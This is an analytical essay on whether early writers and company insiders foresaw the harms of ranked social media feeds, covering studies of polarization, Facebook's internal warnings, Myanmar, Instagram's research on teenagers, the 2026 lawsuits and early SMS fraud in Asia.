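Eli Pariser, the board president of the campaigning group MoveOn, wrote *The Filter Bubble* (2011) about software that people already used. Pariser dated the change to 4 December 2009, when Google began using 57 signals to personalise everyone's search results. During BP's oil spill in 2010, Pariser asked two friends, both left-leaning women in the American Northeast, to search for "BP". One got news and the other got investment information. A reviewer quoted in The Week ran a similar test with a handful of people, whose results were almost identical. Both tests were too small to be conclusive.

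Pariser's Facebook example is closer to the mechanism. Pariser had made a point of befriending conservatives, but their links disappeared from the main feed, apparently because Pariser clicked on them less often than on links from progressive friends. Pariser thought the bubble had three new features, none of which Sunstein's menus had: each user is alone in it, cannot see how the software built it, and never chose to enter it.

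By then, according to Pariser, 36% of Americans under thirty were getting news through social networking sites, so ranked feeds were reaching mass deployment at least among the young. Van Alstyne and Brynjolfsson published about 13 years before Facebook's first ranking algorithm, Sunstein eight years before it, and Pariser about two years after it.

Pariser also made a more specific claim about what feeds would hide. In a May 2011 Democracy Now! interview, *Eli Pariser on The Filter Bubble*, he said that it is easy to click "like" on a friend's marathon and very hard to click it on the tenth year of the war in Afghanistan. This reasoning is sound for a feed that counts likes, and it suggests that such a feed would be too cheerful. But a formula that gives more weight to comments can have the opposite effect, as in the worked example, where the insult ranks first with less than a third as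 many likes.

### Evidence on isolation

The best evidence on isolation comes from experiments that outside researchers ran with Meta, Facebook's owner, around the 2020 US election and published in 2023. In one, they showed a random group of consenting Facebook and Instagram users the newest posts first and compared them with users who kept the ranked feed. In their *Nature* review, *Misunderstanding the harms of online misinformation*, Budak, Nyhan and colleagues (2024) call it the most comprehensive study of its kind that they know of.

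The ranked feed showed people more from politically like-minded sources, as Pariser had said. It also showed them less from untrustworthy sources, which nobody would have expected from the three warnings. After three months, the two groups' political attitudes did not measurably differ. In another of the experiments, with about 23,000 Facebook users, the researchers reduced the amount of content some users saw from like-minded sources by about a third. This had no measurable effect on affective polarization, or how much people dislike the other party and its supporters.

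These results count against the claim that a ranked feed, by itself, makes its readers more partisan within a few months. They are much weaker evidence about what ranking has done to politics as a whole. Someone who switches to a newest-first feed still reads posts by people competing for attention in ranked feeds. Narayanan notes that American politicians learned to be less civil because uncivil posts got more attention. If so, users in both groups were reading the ruder posts, and comparing the groups would not reveal this effect. Budak and colleagues accept that probably nobody can measure the overall effect of social media on society, any more than the effect of television.

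Studies of YouTube audiences tested the claim that recommendations lead ordinary viewers to extremism. Fewer than 10% of viewers saw any video from an extremist channel in autumn 2020, and in the second half of that year 6.3% of users accounted for 79.8% of the exposure to such channels. Only 0.4% of recommendations led to an extremist channel's video. Many viewers of these channels subscribed to them or followed links from sites such as 4chan, and viewers were more likely to have expressed racial resentment and hostile sexism beforehand. In a separate study, researchers trained bots on real people's viewing histories and let them follow YouTube's recommendations. The bots watched less partisan material than the people had.

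Budak and colleagues conclude that audience demand matters more than the algorithm. The same figures support one part of the early warnings. Van Alstyne and Brynjolfsson, like Sunstein, thought the internet would help scattered extremists find each other, which roughly matches the finding that a small group seeks out extreme channels and accounts for most of the viewing. They overreached when they extended the idea to ordinary readers.

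Measurements from late 2020 describe systems that YouTube and Facebook had already tried to repair. YouTube changed its recommendations in 2019, and Facebook made changes after the 2016 election, both under outside criticism. Budak and colleagues acknowledge that the problems may have been worse before those changes. Most of the evidence also comes from the United States and western Europe, so it cannot establish what happened in places such as Myanmar. Only 13% of the hours Facebook devoted in 2020 to finding, labelling and removing false or misleading content went to material from outside the United States.

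Researchers audit a recommender system by querying it, often with accounts set up for the purpose, and recording what it recommends. Hilbert, Thakur and colleagues (2023), in *8% - 10% of algorithmic recommendations are 'bad', but…*, combined 151 audits from 33 studies. On average, about 10% of recommendations were potentially harmful, or 8.9% without three extreme cases. The median across audits was 5.9%. In the audits that also counted beneficial recommendations, about a quarter of recommendations were beneficial.

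That 10% and YouTube's 0.4% can both be correct because they measure different things. Hilbert and colleagues counted misinformation, content unsuitable for children, discrimination and threats to mental health as well as political extremism, and some auditors deliberately sought out harmful content by searching for phrases such as "flat earth". Hilbert and colleagues made no claim about whether the recommendations hurt anyone.

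The audits give some support to the idea of a downward spiral. When auditors started from harmful content, 10.5% of recommendations were harmful, compared with 3.3% when they started from beneficial content. These figures exclude four audits from a study of children's channels on YouTube, where recommendations often led to videos not meant for children. With those audits included, the difference is not statistically significant. Starting from beneficial content also led to more beneficial recommendations, by a wider margin (37.5% against 14.6%).

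Hostility between ordinary political opponents was not one of the categories, so a feed could pass all of these audits and still rank an insult above a budget report.

### Evidence on hostility

In 2018 Facebook changed its ranking to favour what it called "meaningful social interactions", a weighted sum of predicted likes, reactions, comments and reshares. It wanted to show people more posts from friends and family and fewer from brands and the media. According to Narayanan, the change had the opposite of its intended effect because posts that provoked outrage gained reach, as the company's research later showed.

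Independent researchers have since found a similar pattern on Twitter. Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, compared the posts that Twitter's ranking picked for users with the newest posts from the accounts they followed. The ranked posts contained more anger and more hostility towards political opponents, and users said they felt worse about the other side after reading them. Users also did not prefer the political posts the ranking chose for them. This casts some doubt on the claim that feeds simply give people what they want, since users may reply to posts, such as insults, that they did not want to see.

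*Reranking Partisan Animosity in Algorithmic Social Media Feeds Alters Affective Polarization* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2025) reports a ten-day experiment on X that tested whether hostile posts change how readers feel. It involved 1,256 people during the 2024 presidential campaign. A browser extension used a language model to find posts that expressed partisan animosity or antidemocratic attitudes, and moved them up or down the feed. Seeing fewer of these posts made people feel warmer towards the other party and seeing more made them feel colder, in each case by a little over two points on a 100-point scale.

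The 2020 experiments changed the order of the feed or the mix of sources and found no change in users' feelings. The 2024 experiment targeted hostile posts, regardless of who wrote them, and found a change of two points. This could be because the tone of political posts matters more than which side they come from, but other explanations are possible, since the platforms, years and measurements also differed. The two-point change is small, and nobody knows whether it would grow, fade or stay the same over several years.

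Experiments in which people stop using Facebook altogether have also had mixed results. In the United States, leaving had no measurable effect on affective polarization, although people's positions on issues moved closer together. In Bosnia and Herzegovina, people who left became less positive about other groups. This evidence falls well short of showing that social media tore a society apart. The experiments so far support a narrower claim, that engagement ranking promotes hostile political posts and that reading them makes people somewhat more hostile.

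### Hanson's explanation

Early writers seem to have been right about some things, yet many people were still surprised. In *Social Media Lessons*, on the blog Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson argues that people two decades earlier knew nearly as much about computers, the internet and human behaviour as they did when he was writing. He thinks they should have been able to foresee the broad trends, but that forecasters pictured users like themselves.

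Hanson describes the early internet as a small group of mostly young, nerdy men who sat at desks and argued in text about science and world politics. They expected a larger internet to be more of the same, decentralised and more or less anonymous. When everyone else came online, most people turned out to prefer pictures to text and gossip to policy. They also valued loyalty more than neutrality, cared less about privacy, and liked to see how popular they were. These preferences were already evident from the sales of tabloid newspapers.

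The three warnings partly support his view. Van Alstyne and Brynjolfsson wrote about particle physicists, wine lovers and academic specialists, and published a short version of their paper in *Science* under the title "Could the Internet Balkanize Science?". Sunstein regretted that readers would no longer come across an article about endangered species in Madagascar. Pariser wanted to read what conservatives were thinking. All of them feared that people would read too narrowly. They wrote about extremists stirring each other up, but gave little thought to the possibility that the general public would stop scrolling to watch people argue.

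The best reply to Hanson is that the outcome depended on how users, posters and ranking software reacted to each other, so knowing people's tastes was not enough to predict it. Narayanan compares social media to road traffic, where adding a road can slow everybody down. In a simulation of a post spreading through a network, cutting users' chance of seeing it by 10% barely changed its reach, while cutting it by 20% reduced its reach tenfold. Facebook's mistake in 2018 is stronger evidence than a simulation, because the company got the direction of the effect wrong even though it knew who its users were and had more data on them than any forecaster could have had in 2001.

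The result also depended on which measure companies would later choose for their recommendations, and nobody could have deduced that in 1996 or 2001. In 2006 Netflix offered $1 million for a better way to predict users' star ratings of films, which record what people think is good. Social networks could have ranked posts by a similar measure. When Milli and colleagues reordered Twitter posts by what users said they wanted to see, the feed contained less anger and hostility, though possibly more agreement with the user's own side.

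Nobody could have predicted the details, but Hanson claims only that the broad trends were predictable, and on that point his argument is stronger. A careful forecaster in 2001 could have reasoned that advertising would fund free services, that advertisers would pay for attention, and that scandal and conflict attract attention, as tabloid editors already knew. That reasoning would have justified a high probability for "feeds will favour sensational material", but not for "feeds will make voters hate each other", an effect that researchers are still struggling to measure.

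Hanson ends with his own tentative prediction that somebody will eventually make a lot of money from a service for salacious gossip about friends and associates. He gives no date, so the prediction can't strictly be proven wrong.

### What the early writers got right

All three warnings reach step 3 of the four-step scale because each specifies who would suffer and how, but none reaches step 4. The table below gives separate scores for their content.

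| Warning | Mechanism | Harm | Scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Van Alstyne and Brynjolfsson, 1996 | Partly right: people and software would filter by interest. No ranking by reaction | Right about fringe groups finding each other, weakly supported for everyone else | None given |
| Sunstein, 2001 | Partly right: personal filters, but mostly ones that users set themselves | The same, with falsehoods spreading in cascades | None given |
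| Pariser, 2011 | Mostly right: hidden software ranks by predicted clicks | Right that feeds favour one's own side, but no measurable effect on attitudes in 2020 | None given |

Pariser came closest to describing the mechanism, but he had already seen it in use. Sunstein's account of cascades has held up better than his account of isolation, although the exposure figures suggest that false stories reach fewer people than the public believes. Americans estimate that 65% of the news they see on social media is misinformation, while untrustworthy sites made up 5.9% of their visits to news sites around the 2016 election. The two figures measure different things, but the gap is too large for that difference to explain all of it.

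The most important harm missing from the warnings is the general amplification of hostility, for which the experimental evidence is now strongest. This omission affects how useful the warnings could have been. Sunstein's favourite remedies included asking partisan websites to link to their opponents and popular sites to link to serious discussion of public issues. In 2001, these remedies would have addressed isolation from opposing views. They might have done some good, since in one experiment that Budak and colleagues cite, people who saw more news from the other side came to dislike that side less. But they would not have changed the ranking formula, which would have given a link to an opponent's angriest post a very high score.

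## What did staff and outside monitors warn of after launch?

Sunstein and Pariser wrote about filtering software as outsiders. Once ranked feeds were running, the companies' own researchers could measure the feeds' effects, and from about 2016 some told their managers that the software was doing harm. They had far better evidence than the early writers, but less left to predict because the harm had usually begun.

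Most of these warnings became public through leaks and lawsuits. Frances Haugen, a product manager who left Facebook in 2021, copied tens of thousands of pages of internal documents, and reporters chose the ones most damaging to the company. No outsider has counted the internal warnings that turned out to be wrong, so we can't tell from the documents how often such warnings were right.

### Facebook's group recommendations, 2016

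In 2016 Monica Lee, a sociologist on Facebook's research staff, found extremist content in more than a third of large German political groups on Facebook. In a presentation, she traced 64% of all joins to extremist groups to Facebook's own recommendation tools, mostly "Groups You Should Join" and "Discover", and concluded that "our recommendation systems grow the problem". Facebook had about 1.9 billion monthly users by the end of that year, so the warning came well after mass deployment. The public learned of it in May 2020, when Jeff Horwitz and Deepa Seetharaman described the presentation in the *Wall Street Journal*.

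The 64% is hard to interpret without a comparison. If the tools also produced 64% of joins to gardening groups, they were promoting all kinds of groups, including extremist ones. Some people who accepted a recommendation would have found the group by themselves. If half of them would have, turning the tools off would have cut joins to extremist groups by 32%, which is still a lot for a change to one feature.

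Facebook set up teams to work on polarisation, and they proposed several fixes. The best documented is "Sparing Sharing", which would have reduced the reach of posts made popular by a small number of hyperactive users. Its supporters argued that these users were more partisan than average and that some might not be ordinary people. Joel Kaplan, the head of policy, objected that the rule could hurt harmless enthusiasts such as a Girl Scout troop. According to the *Journal*, Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, approved the idea but cut its weight by 80% and asked staff not to bring him anything like it again.

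Kaplan's objection has some merit, since a rule against hyperactive users penalises people for how much they post, not what they post. The staff proposal was also politically awkward. Facebook had more far-right than far-left users in the United States, so a neutral rule would have hurt conservative publishers more.

Facebook replied in 2020 that it had learned a lot since 2016 and was no longer the same company. Guy Rosen, its vice president for integrity, listed measures it had taken, including a policy of not recommending groups that repeatedly broke its rules. In October 2020 it stopped recommending political groups to Americans before the election. In January 2021, more than four years after Lee's presentation, Zuckerberg said this would become permanent and worldwide. The Markup, a news site that collected data from volunteers' feeds, reported that same month that Facebook was still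 recommending political groups to some of them.

### The 2018 change to Facebook's weights

The "meaningful social interactions" formula of January 2018 gave a like one point, an emoji reaction or a plain reshare five points, and a substantial comment 30. Zuckerberg presented the change as good for users' well-being and said he expected people to spend less time on the site. Internal documents that the *Journal* published in September 2021 showed that the company also wanted to reverse a decline in comments and other interactions that had lasted throughout 2017.

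One objection came before the change, in 2017, when Facebook had begun giving emoji reactions five times the weight of a like. A staff member warned then that favouring controversial posts could lead to more spam, abuse and clickbait, Jeremy Merrill and Will Oremus reported in the *Washington Post*. Of the internal warnings, this one comes closest to a forecast. The staff member identified the mechanism and part of the harm before anyone had measured either, but did not predict how large the harm would be or when it would occur.

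Later objections were based on observed effects. In autumn 2018 Jonah Peretti, the chief executive of the online publisher BuzzFeed, wrote to a senior Facebook official that the new ranking was rewarding BuzzFeed's most divisive articles. In April 2019 Facebook researchers reported complaints from political parties in Europe. One Polish party's social media team estimated that the change had shifted its posts from an even split of positive and negative to 80% negative. Facebook data scientists also found that misinformation and violent content were unusually common among heavily reshared posts.

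These reports are good evidence that publishers and politicians believed the formula rewarded hostility and adjusted to it. They are weaker evidence of how large the effect was, since party staff have a reason to blame Facebook for their own negative campaigning.

In April 2020 an integrity team proposed several remedies to Zuckerberg, including no longer boosting posts that the software predicted long chains of strangers would reshare. Facebook had already stopped boosting such posts about civic matters and health. According to the team's notes, Zuckerberg was open to testing a wider version but would not launch it if it greatly reduced the interaction that the 2018 formula was meant to produce. Lars Backstrom, a vice president of engineering, later told the *Journal* that people will find ways to exploit any optimisation, and that the integrity team existed to limit the damage. Zuckerberg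 said that deliberately making users angry would be illogical, because advertisers do not want to appear beside angry posts.

Facebook reduced the weight of the angry reaction in steps, to zero in September 2020. Its data scientists then found that users saw less misinformation and graphic violence, while their activity on the site did not fall. The precaution's cost *C* was therefore close to nothing, so under the expected-cost rule even a doubtful warning would have justified it in 2017. Nobody knew then that the cost was so low, but a test on a small share of users could have shown it.

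### Myanmar, 2013 to 2018

People warned of a much worse harm in Myanmar, and several of the warnings came before most people there had Facebook. Steve Stecklow of Reuters reported in 2018 that Aela Callan, an Australian documentary maker, met Elliot Schrage, Facebook's head of communications and policy, in November 2013 and described the hate speech spreading on the site against the Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority. Schrage put Callan in touch with staff who worked on expanding internet access, which did little to help.

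In spring 2014 Susan Benesch, a human rights lawyer who founded the Dangerous Speech Project, told a Facebook research team in California that there was "an appreciable risk of mass violence" in Myanmar, according to Type Investigations, an American non-profit newsroom. She was passing on the concerns of activists there who had already tried to reach the company. That July, a false rape accusation that spread on Facebook set off riots in Mandalay in which two people died. In May 2015 David Madden, who ran a technology centre in Yangon, gave a talk at Facebook's headquarters comparing the company's possible role in Myanmar to that of radio in the Rwandan genocide.

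Facebook translated its rules into Burmese and set up a channel through which activists could report dangerous posts quickly. It also worked with them on digital stickers to discourage hate speech, which Benesch considered a tiny step but better than nothing. Benesch told Type Investigations that in 2014 Facebook had nobody on its staff who could read Burmese and sent such work to a translation company in Dublin. A Facebook spokesperson denied that Facebook relied on the Dublin company. Automatic translation was not a reliable substitute, since it turned one post calling for the killing of every Muslim in the country into a harmless sentence about rainbows.

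On 25 August 2017, after Rohingya militants attacked police posts, Myanmar's army began a campaign of killing, rape and arson that drove more than 700,000 Rohingya into Bangladesh. The UN's human rights chief called it a textbook example of ethnic cleansing. A UN fact-finding mission reported in 2018 that Facebook had been a useful instrument for people spreading hate, in a country where, for most users, Facebook was the internet. The mission called the company's response slow and ineffective, and called for an investigation into how far posts had led to violence.

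Facebook commissioned its own review from the consultancy Business for Social Responsibility and published it in November 2018. The company accepted the review's conclusion that Facebook had not done enough to stop people from using the platform to incite violence. By then it had removed the army chief's account and was hiring about 100 Burmese speakers to review posts.

These warnings reach step 3 of the four-step scale. Benesch's is close to step 4 because it gave a place, a harm and a rough idea of the probability, but it lacked a date and a number. It also came after a first instance of the harm, the communal violence that killed hundreds of people in western Myanmar in 2012.

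The warning came about three years before the mass harm. It also came before mass deployment in Myanmar, though not in the rest of the world. Facebook had at most a couple of million users there in 2014 and around 18 million by 2018, after mobile phones became cheap. A company with revenue of $12.5 billion in 2014 could have hired 100 Burmese speakers that year. It is much less certain how much harm they would have prevented. The army carried out the killings, and it had guns, radio and its own network of fake accounts. Moderators could have removed some of the incitement, but it is hard to believe they could have stopped the campaign.

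### A warning that YouTube heeded, 2018 to 2019

Guillaume Chaslot, an engineer who worked on YouTube's recommendations until 2013, built a program that followed them from video to video and recorded where they led. In February 2018 he told the *Guardian* that the recommendations favoured divisive and conspiratorial videos because these kept people watching. YouTube disputed his method. In March the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci made a similar argument in the *New York Times*.

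In January 2019 YouTube said it would recommend fewer "borderline" videos, those that came close to breaking its rules or could misinform people in harmful ways. Its examples were miracle cures, claims that the earth is flat, and falsehoods about the attacks of 11 September 2001. Human evaluators rated sample videos, and YouTube trained software on the ratings to find others. The videos stayed on the site, and subscribers still saw them.

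In December 2019 YouTube reported a 70% fall in the time Americans spent watching such videos when they were recommended from channels the viewers did not subscribe to. Marc Faddoul, Chaslot and Hany Farid checked from outside the company, using more than eight million recommendations gathered over 15 months. They found in 2020 that conspiracy videos were about 40% less common among recommendations than when YouTube announced the change. The share had fallen further before partly recovering. YouTube's figure measures watch time, the other measures frequency, and Chaslot was evaluating a response to his own warning, but both figures suggest a large fall.

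YouTube acted about a year after the public warning. The fix was fairly cheap for the company because it applied to less than 1% of videos. Nobody has shown how much harm it prevented, and that is harder to show when a fix works. If a company acts on a warning and the problem shrinks, later researchers will find little harm, and the warning can look like a false alarm.

### Instagram's research on teenagers

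Facebook (now Meta), which owns Instagram, studied the app's effect on teenagers from 2019 using interviews, diaries and surveys. Researchers wrote on a 2019 slide that "we make body image issues worse for one in three teen girls". A March 2020 slide reported that Instagram made 32% of the girls who had felt bad about their bodies feel worse. *The Wall Street Journal*, which published the findings in September 2021, reported that the researchers had posted them on an internal message board and that Mark Zuckerberg had received a presentation on them in 2020. In March 2021, Zuckerberg told Congress that research showed social apps could benefit mental health.

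Pratiti Raychoudhury, Facebook's head of research, replied that the *Journal* had left out most of the results. Of the girls who had felt bad about their bodies, 22% said Instagram made them feel better and about 46% said it made no difference. Body image was the only one of 12 topics, including loneliness and anxiety, on which more struggling girls said Instagram made things worse than said it made them better. Some of the research involved only 40 teenagers.

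Both accounts fit the documents. The slide overstated the finding, since "one in three teen girls" should have been one in three of those with body image problems. A survey cannot establish the cause either, because a girl who feels bad after looking at Instagram may not know how she would have felt without it. The finding was still specific enough to act on, because it identified a group, a topic and a plausible mechanism, which was comparison with other people's edited photographs.

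Facebook paused work on a version of Instagram for children under 13 shortly after the disclosures. It had already tested hiding like counts, which did not measurably improve teenagers' well-being. Instagram still made hiding likes an option in May 2021, partly because managers expected the press and parents to welcome it.

Two other pieces of internal evidence came out later. In October 2021 Arturo Béjar, a former director of engineering who had returned as a consultant, wrote to Zuckerberg and other executives about a user survey. It found that 13% of those aged 13 to 15 had received an unwanted sexual advance on Instagram within the previous week. Meta says it has since introduced many protections for teenagers. Court filings unsealed in November 2025 described "Project Mercury", a study that Facebook planned in 2019 with the research company Nielsen. People who gave up Facebook for a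 week reported less depression, anxiety and loneliness. The company ended the project, and its spokesman Andy Stone said this was because the method was flawed. The study did have an obvious weakness, since participants who know what is being tested may report the improvement they expect.

### The trials of 2026

In March 2026 two American juries found against Meta within a day of each other. Jurors in New Mexico ordered it to pay $375 million for misleading consumers about the safety of its platforms and failing to protect young users from child predators, according to Michigan Public's *Jury orders Meta and Google to pay woman $6 million* (2026). In August a judge in the same case ordered Meta to pay another $567 million for treatment and prevention programmes, ruling that it had helped fuel the state's youth mental health crisis, according to ABC News' *Meta ordered to pay $567M by New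 Mexico court* (2026).

The Los Angeles jury heard the case of Kaley, a 20-year-old woman who said she had become addicted to social media as a child. It found Meta and Google negligent in designing their platforms and awarded $6 million, with Meta owing $4.2 million and Google $1.8 million, according to Reuters' *Meta, Google lose US case over social media harm to kids* (2026). Half of the award was compensatory and half punitive. The suit also accused the companies of failing to warn users of the risk of addiction, according to Law360's *Jury Returns Verdict Of $6M In ‘Addiction’ Trial Against Meta, YouTube* (2026).

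American law largely protects platforms from liability for what their users post, so Kaley's lawyers concentrated on design features such as autoplay and endless feeds. They also relied on evidence about what staff had known. According to *Trial Update* (2026) by Class Law Group, a law firm that represents plaintiffs, a former Meta safety researcher testified that "addiction" had become a "dirty word" at Instagram and that staff who studied it could attract unwanted attention from their leaders. If the testimony is accurate, it is another reason to be careful with the internal record, because a company that discourages a line of research will have fewer warnings in its files.

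The judge in Los Angeles refused in June to overturn the verdict or order a new trial. Meta appealed on 7 July and YouTube said it would too, according to ABC News' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026). Meta maintains that teenage mental health is "profoundly complex and cannot be linked to a single app", and has said it will also appeal against the New Mexico verdict. A second Los Angeles trial ended during jury selection, after Meta and then Snap, the owner of Snapchat, settled with the plaintiffs. Law360's *Snap Inks 11th Hour Deals Ending Social Media Harm Trial* reported Snap's settlement.

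The states' case went to trial in federal court in Oakland on 18 August. On 26 August, before a verdict, Meta agreed to settle with 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories, and the judge approved the deal the same day, according to Law360's *Meta Judge Quickly OKs $17B Deal Over Social Media Harms*. Meta will pay at least $12.1 billion over ten years. Another $5 billion depends on whether other large platforms adopt similar protections, according to the Washington Examiner's *Meta agrees to pay up to $17.1 billion*. Texas settled separately for more than $1 billion.

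Under the settlement, Meta must limit users under 18 to two hours a day on Facebook and Instagram combined and block them between midnight and 6 a.m., unless a parent lifts the limits. It must also offer them a feed without personalised ranking and stop showing them the number of likes, among other terms listed in the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026). Hiding likes had made no measurable difference in Instagram's own test. Meta admitted no wrongdoing, and individuals and school districts can still sue, according to JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026).

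The largest sum came from a separate New Mexico case about privacy, hate speech and misinformation. In October Judge Francis Mathew ordered Meta to pay $25 billion for 26 deceptive statements made over more than 11 years. Mathew found that Facebook had continued to make promises after its employees warned that it could not keep them, according to Hendricks (2026), in *'No corporation is too powerful'*. Meta argued that the state never showed that any New Mexican had seen, relied on or been harmed by the statements, and has signalled that it will appeal.

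That defence did not prevent the penalty, since the law punished the deception. A court can therefore find that a company ignored or hid its employees' warnings without deciding whether the warnings were right.

Kaley's verdict concerns harm to only one person. The civil jury had to decide whether the companies' negligence was more likely than not a substantial factor in her problems. Meta's lawyers put the question more narrowly, as whether her struggles would have existed without Instagram, according to Bloomberg Government's *Meta, Google Pivot in Addiction Trial to Accuser’s History*. Neither question covers what Instagram does to teenagers in general. The plaintiffs are also far from a random sample, because they believe social media hurt them badly enough to sue.

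An app can seriously harm many teenagers while barely changing the average. Suppose an app has 20 million teenage users. It worsens the mental health of one in 50 by a full standard deviation (roughly the distance from the middle of the population to the worst sixth) and doesn't affect the rest. The average falls by 0.02 standard deviations, which most studies would miss, yet 400,000 teenagers have a good claim in court. Conversely, a study that finds an average effect cannot show whether the app harmed a particular plaintiff.

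### The dispute over teenage mental health

In a government survey, 36% of American high-school girls reported persistent sadness or hopelessness in 2011, 57% in 2021 and 53% in 2023. In *The Anxious Generation* (2024), Jonathan Haidt, a social psychologist at New York University, blames smartphones and social media for much of the rise. He points out that rates of depression and self-harm began to climb in several rich countries in the early 2010s, just as smartphones spread among teenagers.

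Candice Odgers, a psychologist at the University of California, Irvine, replied in *Nature* that hundreds of researchers had looked for large effects and mostly found no effects, small effects or mixed results. Odgers argued that where heavy use and poor mental health go together, unhappy teenagers may be turning to social media rather than being made unhappy by it. Odgers also worries that wrongly blaming social media will draw money and attention away from other causes, such as poverty and violence.

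Part of the disagreement is over which number to use. Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski (2019) analysed surveys of 355,358 adolescents and found that digital technology use explained at most 0.4% of the variation in their well-being. Jean Twenge, Haidt and colleagues (2022) objected that this combined boys with girls and television with Instagram. For girls and social media alone, they found correlations of about 0.15 to 0.20. Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation explained, so 0.20 means 4%, ten times the earlier figure. Neither analysis can show whether technology use affects well-being or the reverse.

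Experiments and natural experiments can, at least in principle, test whether social media affects mental health. Luca Braghieri and colleagues (2022) used Facebook's staggered arrival at American colleges between 2004 and 2006 to compare students' mental health before and after it arrived. Christopher Ferguson (2024) pooled 27 experiments, most of which asked people to cut down on social media. Hunt Allcott and colleagues (2025) paid about 35,000 adults to leave Facebook or Instagram before the 2020 election and compared those who stayed away for six weeks with those who left for one.

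| Study | Who took part | Effect on mental health, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Braghieri and colleagues | College students, as Facebook arrived | 0.085 worse |
| Ferguson | Participants in 27 experiments, mostly young adults | 0.088, not distinguishable from zero |
| Allcott and colleagues, Facebook | Adults who left for six weeks | 0.060 better |
| Allcott and colleagues, Instagram | Adults who left for six weeks | 0.041 better, mainly among women under 25 |

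Haidt and his colleague Zach Rausch dispute Ferguson's reading, mainly because the pooled experiments include very short ones in which people may have been going through withdrawal. But the two sides' estimates are close, and they disagree more about what the estimates imply.

If girls' mental health follows a bell curve and the survey counts everyone below a fixed point, a rise from 36% to 57% means the whole curve moved by about 0.53 standard deviations. Effects between 0.04 and 0.09 would account for roughly 8% to 17% of that. The comparison is loose, since the studies covered older people and used other measures. But to explain most of the rise, social media would have to harm teenage girls several times as much as it harmed these participants.

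Haidt answers that a girl who gives up Instagram while her friends keep it may lose touch with them, so an experiment on individuals understates what would happen if everybody left together. The same problem limits the experiments on political feeds. Braghieri and colleagues partly avoid it, because Facebook arrived at whole colleges at once, and they found an effect of only 0.085. But the early Facebook they studied had no ranked feed or smartphone app.

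A committee of the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine concluded in December 2023 that the research did not support the claim that social media changes adolescent health across the population. It also found that social media can harm some young people, which is compatible with the verdict in Kaley's case.

Studies that follow the same children over time have not settled whether social media use leads to depression. Jason Nagata and colleagues (2025) followed 11,876 American children from the age of nine or ten for three years. When a child's use of social media rose above that child's own average, depressive symptoms tended to rise a year later, but more depressive symptoms did not predict more use. That counts against Odgers's suggestion that depression leads to heavier use, rather than the reverse. University of Manchester researchers followed about 25,000 English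 pupils aged 11 to 14 over three school years and found no evidence that heavier use led to later anxiety or depression.

Changes that apply to a whole age group at once would be a better test of Haidt's argument. Since 10 December 2025, Australia has required platforms to keep out children under 16, and the American settlement will limit most teenagers' time on Facebook and Instagram. Teenagers who evade the rules or move to other apps will make the results of both harder to interpret.

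## Was fraud by text and chat message predicted?

Early warnings about fraud by text are easier to check than early warnings about Instagram. Researchers still disagree about whether Instagram harms the average teenager, but fraud clearly harms its victims, who can usually say what was in the message and how much they lost. Dating the warnings is more difficult, because fraud by text was common in Taiwan, China and the Philippines before American and European security firms named it.

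### Why text messages suit fraud

A text message (SMS) travels through a message centre to the recipient's phone, which displays whatever sender the network reports and cannot check it. Businesses can send texts under a name instead of a number, and for years most countries let anyone use any name. Phones also group texts by sender, so a false warning sent under a bank's name can appear directly below the bank's real messages. In a wave of such texts that began in December 2021, 790 customers of the Singaporean bank OCBC lost S$13.7 million.

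Operators had good reason to accept texts from almost anywhere. Enck, Traynor and colleagues (2005) noted in *Exploiting Open Functionality in SMS-Capable Cellular Networks* that operators earned up to 10 cents for each text a phone sent or received. The large American operators let anyone send texts free from their websites, and once such a text reached the message centre it looked the same as one from a phone. Because sending was cheap, text fraud, like email spam, could be profitable even if very few recipients fell for it. In 2005 one bank customer in Beijing lost about $38,000 to fraudulent texts (China Daily, 2005), enough to pay for about 380,000 texts at 10 cents each.

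People also seem to trust texts. The *Enterprise Mobile Messaging Fraud Framework*, by the mobile industry trade body MEF, cites research in which consumers trusted SMS more than any other channel for dealing with companies. MEF has an interest in that finding, but it is plausible. Texts are also so short and plain that a forger has little to imitate. Enck and colleagues put a forged notice from the operator Cingular next to a real one, and the two look almost alike.

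### Early fraud in Asia, 2003 to 2005

In February 2003 Taiwan's Consumers' Foundation warned people about texts such as "Hi, I am your old friend, long time no see", according to the Taipei Times (2003). Anyone who called the number reached an overseas line that could cost several thousand Taiwan dollars. Police had cut off nearly 900 suspect lines in two months, and a police official argued that operators should block the texts, since they all passed through the operators' networks. Taiwan already had more mobile subscriptions than people, so the warning came after mass deployment there.

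Fraudsters in the Philippines texted people that they had won a raffle and needed to pay tax on the prize. The country's anti-money-laundering council estimated that the fraudsters took at least 5 million pesos in 2003, then about $90,000. The telecoms regulator blocked 387 SIM cards that year, but a new one cost only 100 pesos. The Philippine Star's *After pyramiding comes text scams* (2004) blamed the phone companies, which had gone to court to stop a 2000 rule that would have made them record the names and addresses of prepaid customers. The companies had argued that registration would raise costs for users.

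The rule of 2000 may look farsighted in the column only because of hindsight. Registration can serve many purposes, and the column includes no statement from 2000 that predicted raffle fraud. Even in 2005 there was little official evidence. The Philippine Star's *Text scams flourish despite NTC regulations* (2005) reports that the regulator's Central Visayas office had received 28 complaints from victims by January, and that complaints had fallen since the previous year. The Philippines did not pass a law requiring SIM registration until October 2022.

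China had a much bigger problem. In June 2004 its police ministry began a two-month campaign against text and internet fraud, as Xinhua's *Nation to fight text message, Internet fraud* (2004) reported. The fraud had started in Fujian province, where police had solved 155 cases in the previous two months, and had spread to at least five other provinces. Fraudsters registered phones under false names and texted people about lottery prizes or cheap smuggled goods. They then asked anyone who replied to pay for taxes, postage or insurance.

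By August 2005, people in Shanghai were receiving texts about purchases they had not made, according to China Daily (2005). They were told to protect their accounts by going to a cash machine and transferring their money to another account. Between 30 September and 7 October, Beijing police received more than 600 reports of thefts by people posing as banks in texts. *Short message to scamsters* (Jiang, 2005) reports four cases, publicised by the police ministry that November, in which victims lost between 200,000 and 20 million yuan (up to $2.46 million). By then, according to the Taipei Times (2005), China had 383 million mobile users, and banking scams made up 44% of the illegal texts police had found since the start of November.

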